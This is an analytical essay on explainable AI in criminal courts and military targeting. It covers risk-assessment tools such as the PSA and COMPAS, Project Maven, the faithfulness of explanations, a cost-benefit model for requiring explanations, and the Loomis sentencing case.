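# Explainable AI in Weapons and Courts: Why Explanation Matters More When Errors Are Costly

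## What does it mean for an AI system to explain a decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the rule-based "expert systems" of early AI research. Interest revived with the spread of neural networks, which learn from data and whose inner steps are hard to follow. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a programme also called XAI. Explanation matters a great deal in courts and armed forces, where a wrong output can put someone in jail or get someone killed.

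### The systems in use

Courts in parts of the United States use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), informs decisions about release before trial, though the judge is free to disagree with it. It uses nine facts, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed hearings. According to *How the PSA Works*, APPR's guide for courts that use the tool, each fact carries a fixed number of points. Software adds up the points and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence.

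Software also produces evidence. A US advisory committee drafted a rule for AI output that amounts to an expert's opinion but decided in May 2026 not to advance it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee's example, cited in Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis. Forensic analysis by algorithm would belong to the same category.

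Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are newer to the courtroom. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of US federal judges. More than 60% of the 112 who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and mostly for legal research and document review. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 7.3% of the respondents used AI to summarise text or audio, and 1.8%, about two judges, used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents.

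Other countries have gone further. Brazilian courts run more than 170 AI tools, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026), and OECD's *GaIA* (2026) describes an assistant that helps Brazilian appellate judges draft case summaries and judgments. Zheng reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that a system built by the main court in Shenzhen, China, now covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation.

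The Pentagon's Project Maven trained image recognition software on drone footage and other imagery to find objects in pictures and video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software picked out a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A survivor said they were labourers driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim.

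A decision-support system recommends a decision, which a person then approves or rejects. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that military versions can filter and flag information, forecast an enemy's movements, or recommend a course of action, including whom or what to attack and in what order. One method they describe marks a person as a potential target when data on his daily habits correlates with that of people already under suspicion. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes such systems as fully integrated into today's armed conflicts.

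The largest known example is probably the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines many streams of intelligence for commanders. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its number of users had doubled since January to over 100,000. A senior Pentagon official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes.

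An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whether a system counts as one can depend on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the system selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator. Someone who has to approve a strike can ask for reasons first, but with an autonomous weapon, people have to ask before activation or after the attack. Humans remain legally responsible in both cases, as ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* stresses.

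### What "why?" can mean

In an invented case, Daniel Reyes, 24, is under arrest for burglary. He has another charge pending and one old conviction for shoplifting, and he missed a hearing fourteen months ago. A court's scoring tool rates his risk of missing trial at 8 out of 10, and his lawyer asks why.

She may want to know how her score was calculated. Everyone starts with 1 point. The pending charge adds 2, the conviction adds 1 and the recent missed hearing adds 4. (The points are fictional, but the real Public Safety Assessment uses these kinds of fact for its missed-court score.) This calculation is an explanation because it shows what caused the system's output. She may also ask for a deeper explanation of why a missed hearing counts for 4, which depends on the past cases the tool's makers used to set the weights. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements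 Analysis*, make this point with a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know what in the image caused the mistake, and also what in the training caused it, because that may suggest where else the system will go wrong.

The lawyer may instead be asking for a justification, meaning reasons and evidence that would make it right or lawful to hold her client, whether or not they caused the decision. If local law allows detention only when nothing milder, such as supervision or a text-message reminder, would bring him back to court, a justification has to address whether those milder measures would work. The points table contains no such reasons or evidence.

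She may instead doubt the facts. A provenance record lists the evidence behind an output, where it came from and when someone last checked it. In Reyes's case, it would show that the missed hearing came from a neighbouring county's database and that nobody has looked at the entry since a clerk typed it in. The lawyer makes a phone call and learns that Reyes was in that county's jail on the morning of the hearing. His score is 4 when the entry is removed.

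Any of these can exist without the others. If the court has only the points table, it knows exactly how the tool reached the 8, but not that the missed hearing is a mistake or whether an 8 warrants jail. If instead the tool's formula is secret and its records are badly kept, but Reyes has bought a one-way ticket abroad and told his brother that he won't be at the trial, detention is well justified even though nobody can explain the 8. A judge who has a source and date for every entry in the file, but no weights, can trust each fact. She still can't tell which facts affected the score, or whether together they justify detaining him.

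The real assessment does well on the first count. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print a person's result on all nine factors in every report, next to the three scores, so a defence lawyer with the public points tables can recalculate the scores. Recalculating them doesn't establish whether a missed hearing listed in the report was the defendant's fault.

Some courts already routinely separate the reasons given for a decision from what caused it. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a procedure in Shenzhen in which the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. Reasoning written after a decision can't have caused it, though it may still be good reasoning. Liu and Li worry that the procedure hardens the judge's initial view. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed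 evidence on this.

### Opaque models and the explanations people attach to them

Reyes's points tool is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. An interpretable model can become opaque just by growing too large. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, is a standard example of an interpretable model, but *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) adds that it must be small enough for people to comprehend.

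Opacity has three sources, and a remedy for one may not work for another. One source is secrecy. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes the American dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in which the courts accepted that the formula was proprietary because the decision had a separate rationale. In war, the state usually holds the secret. Shabibi notes that the number of American strikes that drew on Project Maven's algorithms remains classified. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, if someone can compel it.

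A lack of technical knowledge can also keep people from understanding a decision. Logistic regression, a common statistical formula for estimating probabilities, is readable to anyone with the training, but most defendants and many judges don't have it. An expert witness can help them understand it.

Complexity is the hardest obstacle to explanation because it remains even when the expert has full access to the system. A neural network passes its input through many layers of nonlinear calculation. Sheh and Monteath point out that one could print out every number in the network. The printout would in a sense be a true account of the decision, but it would be useless for all but trivial problems.

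For models like these, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. A common type is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. People also read a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, as an explanation of that answer. Both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought may misstate how the model reached its output.

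Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

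Suppose an opaque model had scored Reyes, and a separate program named the missed hearing as the main factor. The judge finds this sensible and gives the score of 8 some weight, but the model had relied mostly on his postcode. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, who also use the example of a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, think this combination may be the worst case. A faithful explanation would have named the postcode, which the judge would have seen as a poor reason to hold anyone, and she would have been right to discount the score.

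She could not have caught the problem by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also treat a model's reputation for being interpretable as a claim to test. Because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, they would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given task or type of input than label it faithful or unfaithful.

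### The case for justification over explanation

Górski thinks that technical explanations are mostly the wrong kind to give a person affected by a decision. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not to describe her brain activity or her mood that morning. Górski wants the same kind of justification from an institution that relies on AI. He compares the AI to an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert has decided the matter.

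Some evidence supports his view. In earlier studies, several of them his own, people with legal training looked at texts in which software had highlighted the passages that counted most towards its classification. They were unsure what to make of the highlights, which are neither the facts nor the chains of argument that lawyers work with.

Still, the argument applies only partly to criminal courts and war. Górski's worked example is consumer credit in the European Union, where the aim is to give a rejected applicant something to act on. He is also less hostile to explanation than his title suggests, since he proposes adding legal justification to the technical account. He notes that technical explanations can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which the applicant can then argue in court. A justification can't replace that benefit. Similarly, a well-argued memo on why burglars with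 pending charges tend to abscond would never have brought Reyes's postcode to light. Górski accepts that language models could write justifications, but warns that the result may be "seemingly convincing" while containing falsehoods. If so, an institution could attach a respectable legal argument to almost any output.

It seems better to say that a judge or commander needs a justification in order to act lawfully, and needs the explanation and the provenance record to find out whether the machine's output should be part of that justification. Producing all of this takes time and money, and sometimes requires using an interpretable model that predicts less well than an opaque one. Should a court or an army have to produce it before acting on a system's output, and how far should the answer depend on the harm an error would do?

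## Why should costlier errors call for explanation as well as accuracy?

A wrongful detention or a mistaken strike does so much harm that almost any effort to prevent one can seem worthwhile, but this supports explaining a system's output only if explanations prevent such errors. A small model helps show when more harmful errors strengthen the case for explanations and when they weaken it.

### When an explanation is worth its cost

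Suppose a system makes recommendations, and a person reviews each one before anybody acts on it. Whether she should also get an explanation depends on six quantities:

- p, the share of recommendations that are wrong
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong one
- d, the detection gain, meaning the rise in the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch when they have explanations
- f, the extra share of right recommendations that reviewers reject because of the explanations
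- B, the benefit lost each time they do so
- c, the cost of producing and reading an explanation

An explanation saves L whenever it lets the reviewer catch an error she would have missed, which happens in a share p·d of all cases. It forfeits B whenever it puts her off a good recommendation, in a share (1−p)·f of cases, and it costs c every time. The average net value per recommendation is therefore:

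p·d·L − (1−p)·f·B − c

The table gives results for invented numbers. In every row, the system is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), explanations lead reviewers to reject an extra 2% of correct recommendations (f = 0.02), and c is 0.01.

| Case | d | L | B | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap errors | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.014 |
| Costly errors | 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 1.471 |
| Costly errors, misleading explanations | −0.05 | 100 | 1 | −0.279 |
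| Costly errors, costly refusals | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | −0.41 |

Explanations that help reviewers catch an extra 30% of errors are not quite worth having when an error does no more harm than a lost benefit, but they clearly are when it does a hundred times as much. They break even when an error does about 1.9 times as much harm as a lost benefit (L ≈ 1.9), so the stakes don't have to be extreme to justify explanations with a detection gain this large.

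A negative d means that reviewers catch fewer errors with explanations than without. This could happen if a plausible but unfaithful explanation reassures a judge who would otherwise have asked questions. More harmful errors then strengthen the case against explanations, with a net loss of about 0.03 per recommendation when L is 1 and 0.28 when L is 100. High stakes multiply the effect of explanations on errors, whether good or bad, and finding out which it is requires experiments with real reviewers.

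The last row of the table covers cases where refusing is also dangerous. Imagine a naval officer with seconds to decide whether to fire at what her system identifies as an incoming missile. Firing would be a catastrophe if the object is an airliner, and so would hesitating if it is a missile. B is therefore about as large as L, and explanations do net harm even though they expose errors. An f of 2% is probably optimistic here, since reading the explanation uses up the time she has. Courts face a milder version. Rejecting a sound recommendation to detain someone can mean a missed trial or a new victim, and people disagree about how that compares with jailing a person who would have returned to court.

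### What the model leaves out

The formula averages losses, so one loss of 100 counts the same as a hundred losses of 1. That seems wrong when the large loss is a death. A court that jails the wrong person can release and compensate him, though he may have lost his job by then. Nobody can reverse a strike, so a check can help someone wrongly targeted only if it happens before the strike.

The model also takes p as known. In practice, p is estimated from tests, which can miss rare failures. A flaw that shows up once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, like the war with Iran, one would expect it to appear once or twice.

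Someone who can see what a system relies on may find a flaw before it does harm. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in some of the images. The word referred to the X-ray equipment, not to anything the X-ray showed. It probably helped the network's predictions because hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. A model like that can do well in testing and then fail at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin thinks an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem.

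Conditions can also change after testing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed users air quality ratings from a proprietary model. Rudin reports that it rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Heavy smoke may have been unlike anything the model had learned from, but outsiders couldn't check because its makers kept it secret. The problem is worse in war, because an enemy changes his behaviour on purpose. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, even the philosopher Wood (2024), who doubts that explanations do much for soldiers, accepts that training can't cover every scenario from every angle and in all weather.

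Finally, a person affected by a decision may have a claim to an explanation whether or not it lowers the error rate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, are sceptical of much of the worry about opaque systems, but they point out that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. *“Just” accuracy?* makes a similar argument, on grounds of procedural fairness, about AI that helps allocate medical resources. Reyes's lawyer could contest the missed hearing only because she knew that it had raised his score. This reason is strong in court but much weaker before a strike, because the target doesn't know that he is being considered. Only a reviewing officer could raise doubts on his behalf, though investigators or relatives may ask for the reasons afterwards.

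### Why not just use the most accurate system?

The main objection is that if errors do so much harm, courts and armies should use whichever system makes the fewest, even if it is opaque. The philosopher Alex John London has argued this for medicine. One of his examples is lithium, which physicians prescribe although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. Chan (2023) tries to answer this example in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, which argues against London, he thinks accuracy backed by empirical evidence matters most. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that a preference for interpretable systems has even been called "lethal prejudice".

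This objection is strong. If a hospital chooses the more readable of two systems and a patient dies of a tumour the other would have found, the readability does little to make up for his death.

But the errors that hurt people are the ones that get past the reviewer, and that depends on the reviewer as well as on the system. Suppose reviewers catch a share b of errors without any help. An opaque system with error rate p then lets through p·(1−b). An explainable system that is less accurate by x has an error rate of p + x, but reviewers catch a share b + d of its errors, so it lets through (p + x)·(1−b−d). The two systems let through equally many errors when:

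x = p·d / (1−b−d)

With p = 0.05, d = 0.3 and b = 0.4, x is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The opaque system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers miss 60% of its errors. The explainable system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers miss 30%. With either system, 3% of all recommendations are errors that somebody acts on.

L doesn't appear in this formula. An undetected error does the same harm whichever system made it, so raising the stakes doesn't by itself favour the more accurate system. But higher stakes do make the other drawbacks of a less accurate system with explanations matter less by comparison. It makes fewer good recommendations, and its explanations take effort and lead reviewers to reject some of the good ones. Counting these drawbacks, and using the earlier values of B = 1, f = 0.02 and c = 0.01, the accuracy worth giving up is about 4.7 points when L is 100, 3 points when L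 is 10, and nothing when L is 1. So if explanations expose errors, higher stakes make it easier to justify a less accurate system that people can check.

This result depends heavily on the assumed detection gain of 30 points. If the gain were 5 points, it would be worth giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy. If d is negative, the explainable system would have to be the more accurate of the two.

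London's argument has its own weakness, because no one can follow the advice to use the most accurate system without trustworthy measurements of accuracy. Researchers can test a drug they don't understand by giving it to some patients and not to others, but courts and armies get much poorer feedback. A court that detains a defendant until trial never finds out whether he would have come back, and an army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed.

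Even a system with high measured accuracy may be unsafe for the job it is given. In a well-known case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The network's predictions were right for patients who got the usual treatment, but using them to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. Testing a system for the exact job it will do is a fair remedy, as defenders of opaque models can argue, but a tester has to think of the problem first. With an interpretable model, anyone who looked could see its odd treatment of asthma.

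Chan would allow black boxes for patients in dire straits, or where the physician can check the output independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. Both exceptions seem to apply in war. An officer with a missile seconds away is in dire straits, and an analyst who can check a flagged vehicle against a second sensor has less need of an explanation. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. The extra accuracy doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore the black box.

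### How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Predictions of reoffending seem to lose very little accuracy when the model is interpretable. Rudin calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. She finds that complex methods often do no better than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age and past arrests.

Her main example is a short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules did about as well as the commercial COMPAS tool, which needs more than 130 inputs.

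An algorithm found the list, though it looks like something a probation officer might have jotted down. The algorithm looks for the rules that minimise the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the researchers proved theorems that rule out most of them in advance. The search then took less than a minute.

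Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, similarly found that a simple linear formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137. The two features were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got similar results. COMPAS was correct for 65% of the defendants, ordinary people for 64%, and a logistic regression for 68%.

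These comparisons are weaker evidence about opacity than they look. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Its failure to beat three rules suggests that secrecy does not improve accuracy, but is little evidence of how well a truly complex model could perform. Rudin also reports, more relevantly, that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

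Lin and colleagues also tested richer data, adding ten facts about each person, such as employment and substance use. This barely changed how often their model was right, but it improved the model's ranking of people by risk. In one dataset, the half of the group that the model rated riskiest included 80% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 74% for an existing assessment tool and 58% for human participants. The model was still a logistic regression, so the improvement came from the added information and didn't require an opaque model.

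People can also make a model more accurate over time if they can read it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results, which revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Shorter models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. (With 130 independent entries, it would be about 73%.) These are the errors an explanation is most likely to expose, as it did with Reyes's missed hearing.

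When a tool is right 65% of the time, most of its errors are probably ones that an explanation wouldn't reveal. For example, a man with no record and a steady job may get arrested anyway, and no explanation of his score would have warned the judge. This limits d in bail decisions, however good the explanations are.

The case for opaque models is stronger with images and language. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues say that deep networks tend to outperform methods that people can inspect. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) class all systems that run on neural networks, including language models, as opaque both in practice and in principle. No one has built a points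 table that can find a truck in drone footage or draft a judgment. A court or army that wants those abilities has to use an opaque model, and any post-hoc explanation of it may be unfaithful.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would probably make it hard to sell courts a secret risk score, but would not affect most image recognition.

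### People cannot fully explain themselves either

Judges are opaque too, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Someone judging whether a person will reoffend or repay a loan relies heavily on hunches below the level of conscious belief, and may then invent reasons afterward. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance of a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one does, though presumably few credit checkers would give grooming as the reason.

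In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly swapped the pictures. Most people didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think the public objects to opaque algorithms partly because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

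Zerilli and colleagues favour a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they want these explanations to resemble the reasons people give each other, in terms of beliefs and aims, rather than describe the software's inner workings. This is close to Górski's position, and much of what they ask for is justification. Their argument therefore applies mainly to the demand to know what caused an output.

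In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the double standard argument in two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Even if people and machines are equally opaque, the right response might be to demand more explanation from both. Distrust of unexplained human judgment is one reason legal systems have cross-examination, written reasons and appeals. A judge's odd prejudice affects the people who come before her, but a hidden flaw in a tool like COMPAS could be repeated in every courthouse that uses it. According to Dartmouth, COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that algorithms should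 meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

One reply to the claim that people are as opaque as machines is that giving a reason commits the speaker as well as describing a past mental state. If a recruiter says she turned someone down for lack of experience, and then hires a person with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. So she has a motive to act on her stated reason from then on, even if it wasn't what moved her the first time. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, people who had defended the wrong face tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. When a program generates explanations for a separate black box, those explanations don't constrain what the black box does next.

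This seems right, but it helps the next defendant more than the present one, who is in jail because of whatever actually moved the judge. People also have this advantage mainly over opaque models. A published points table commits a court more firmly than a judge can commit herself, since a missed hearing will add the same number of points tomorrow. Developers could hold even an opaque model to a similar standard by testing whether its later outputs fit the reasons it gave earlier.

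### Predictable behaviour and training as an alternative

The ICRC and the Pentagon both consider explainability relevant to responsible use of military AI, but Wood thinks its value for soldiers is easy to exaggerate. He argues in a 2024 paper that soldiers need to know when a system will work and when it won't, and that they can learn this through training without knowing why.

Many autonomous weapons already meet that standard. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and close-in missile defences select targets mainly by speed and heading. Most of these weapons use no AI to select targets, and operators can predict their behaviour well. Other systems are opaque but unlikely to make serious mistakes. AI pilots outperformed humans in several respects in a DARPA dogfighting competition, and Wood sees little danger in their opacity because fighter jets in close combat are unlikely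 to pick the wrong target (in the model, p is very small).

Wood sees problems with explanations even when a person oversees the weapon and could read them. A short explanation may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and might need a computer scientist to interpret it. He also worries that armies given explanations will assume anyone can run the system, treat explainability as a formality, and neglect training. In other words, he expects d to be small or even negative, and f and c to be large.

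Wood's alternative, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), is for soldiers to see themselves as "handlers" of opaque systems, who learn from long familiarity when to trust a system and when to hold it back. He takes the idea from dog handlers. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and he knows which one means that Buddy has smelled food and should go on the leash. He thinks a handler will usually predict a dog better than an animal psychologist who knows more about why dogs behave as they do. His example of what can go wrong without that familiarity is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard that the USS Vincennes shot down after its crew mistook it for a fighter. Wood blames overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and doubts that opacity had anything to do with it.

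This argument is convincing for missile defence, where the threats are fairly uniform, crews can practise against them, and there is no time to read an explanation. But Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. The same is true of arguments in favour of one. Software that proposes people and buildings as targets differs from a guard dog in relevant ways.

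One difference is that Buddy's owner finds out within a minute whether there was food in the bushes, while an officer who approves a target may never learn whether the system was right. People are bad at learning without such feedback. When Lin and colleagues asked participants to predict violent reoffending, those who learned the outcome after each case were right 83% of the time by the end, against 60% for those who didn't. Predicting an arrest differs from predicting what software will do, but there is little reason to think that familiarity with a system would work better without feedback.

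A handler also keeps working with the same dog, but developers may retrain a model within months or even weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version, as Wood and Rebera note. A handler's feel for the old version may then mislead her. Wood wants dedicated handlers for individual systems or small groups of them, which would be hard to arrange for the Maven Smart System's more than 100,000 users. And a general sense of when a system can be trusted isn't enough to tell whether it is right in a particular case. An officer may know from experience that a system is nearly always right about trucks in open desert. To find out whether it is right about this truck, she needs to know what it detected and where the information came from.

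Wood concedes much of this. He says explanations are almost certain to help the engineers who design systems and the people who investigate failures. In the 2026 paper he accepts that black boxes will always be partly unpredictable to their users, which he calls a special challenge for armies. He also allows that familiarity may not lead to good predictions without at least some technical knowledge. This is in some tension with his earlier confidence that the handler would beat the psychologist.

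Wood and Rebera treat a commander's judgment as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might reasonably hand a narrow task, such as intercepting missiles, to an opaque system to save her judgment for harder decisions. But she has to set limits on where and how the system operates, and to do that she needs some idea of the mistakes it might make. Wood and Rebera grant that explainability can help with this, and they say she shouldn't deploy the system if she has no such idea.

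Their default, other things being equal, is not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines processes or reduces the resources needed. This exception is broad, because almost any system an army buys will streamline some process. A commander with neither an explanation nor a reliable error rate also has little basis for judging whether the system improves outcomes.

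## What must a court be told about an AI system that informs its decision?

Judges have to give reasons for most important decisions, and much of the law on AI in the courtroom comes from this duty. AI can interfere with it in two ways. A judge may rely on an output she can't explain, such as a secret risk score, or she may have a language model write an explanation that has little to do with her actual reasons.

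### Why judges give reasons

A judge's reasons let the losing side look for a mistake. If a judge says she is detaining Daniel Reyes, the defendant in the earlier example, because he missed a hearing, his lawyer knows what to investigate. Appeal courts also need reasons so they can check whether the judge weighed the proper factors. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin repeated an old rule that a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining her reasoning has misused her discretion.

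Writing out reasons also helps judges check their own thinking. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify on paper a result that seemed right at the hearing. A judge who has to explain why supervision wouldn't get Reyes back to court may notice that she doesn't know.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind the parties depends on a justification that fits the particular case and that a human judge has written and can defend. He thinks statistical systems can't supply such a justification, because they offer only correlations.

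This seems too strong as a description of existing law. Juries in American and English criminal trials convict without giving reasons. Judges also reason from correlations, for instance when they take a long criminal record as a sign that someone will offend again. But a judge who states this reasoning openly gives the defence something to argue with, which she can't do if she relies on a number whose origin she doesn't know.

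### A secret risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a COMPAS assessment, with bars showing his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three.

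The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences came to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

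Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court found a death sentence unconstitutional partly because it rested on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain.

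The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis's situation was different. He and the judge had seen the same report, which listed 21 questions with his answers, including twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check those answers and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

That access has some value, since a list of inputs would have been enough to expose the false record of Reyes's missed hearing. But Loomis couldn't tell which answers mattered. If he had found that two of the twelve arrests belonged to somebody else, nobody in the courtroom could have said whether his score should drop to 5 or stay the same. With a public points table, his lawyer could have worked it out quickly. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs, so the 21 answers may not have been all that went into his score.

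The dispute about gender shows how little the court knew about COMPAS. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state thought it scored everyone the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account, because the formula was secret. The justices approved the use of gender without knowing how the tool used it, holding that it was acceptable either way because it made the predictions more accurate.

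Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." Over her dissent, it had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool.

The justices ruled against Loomis without dissent but attached conditions. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. And any report containing a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

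- the company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores rest on group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- its makers designed it for prison and probation departments, not for sentencing

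Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The warnings are weak because they are identical for every defendant. They may lead a judge to trust scores less in general, but they don't help her tell a mistaken 8 from a correct one. If she treats every 8 as a 6, a defendant with a mistaken 8 is still worse off than he should be, and she underestimates the risk of a defendant whose 8 is correct. A defendant needs a way to show that his own score is wrong.

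The demand for independent factors also falls short, because such factors can justify a sentence without fully explaining it. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices believed him. If he was right, the score was useless. But people are bad at judging what influenced them, so the score may have affected the sentence after all. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply, since a factor that could never change a decision has no real influence on it.

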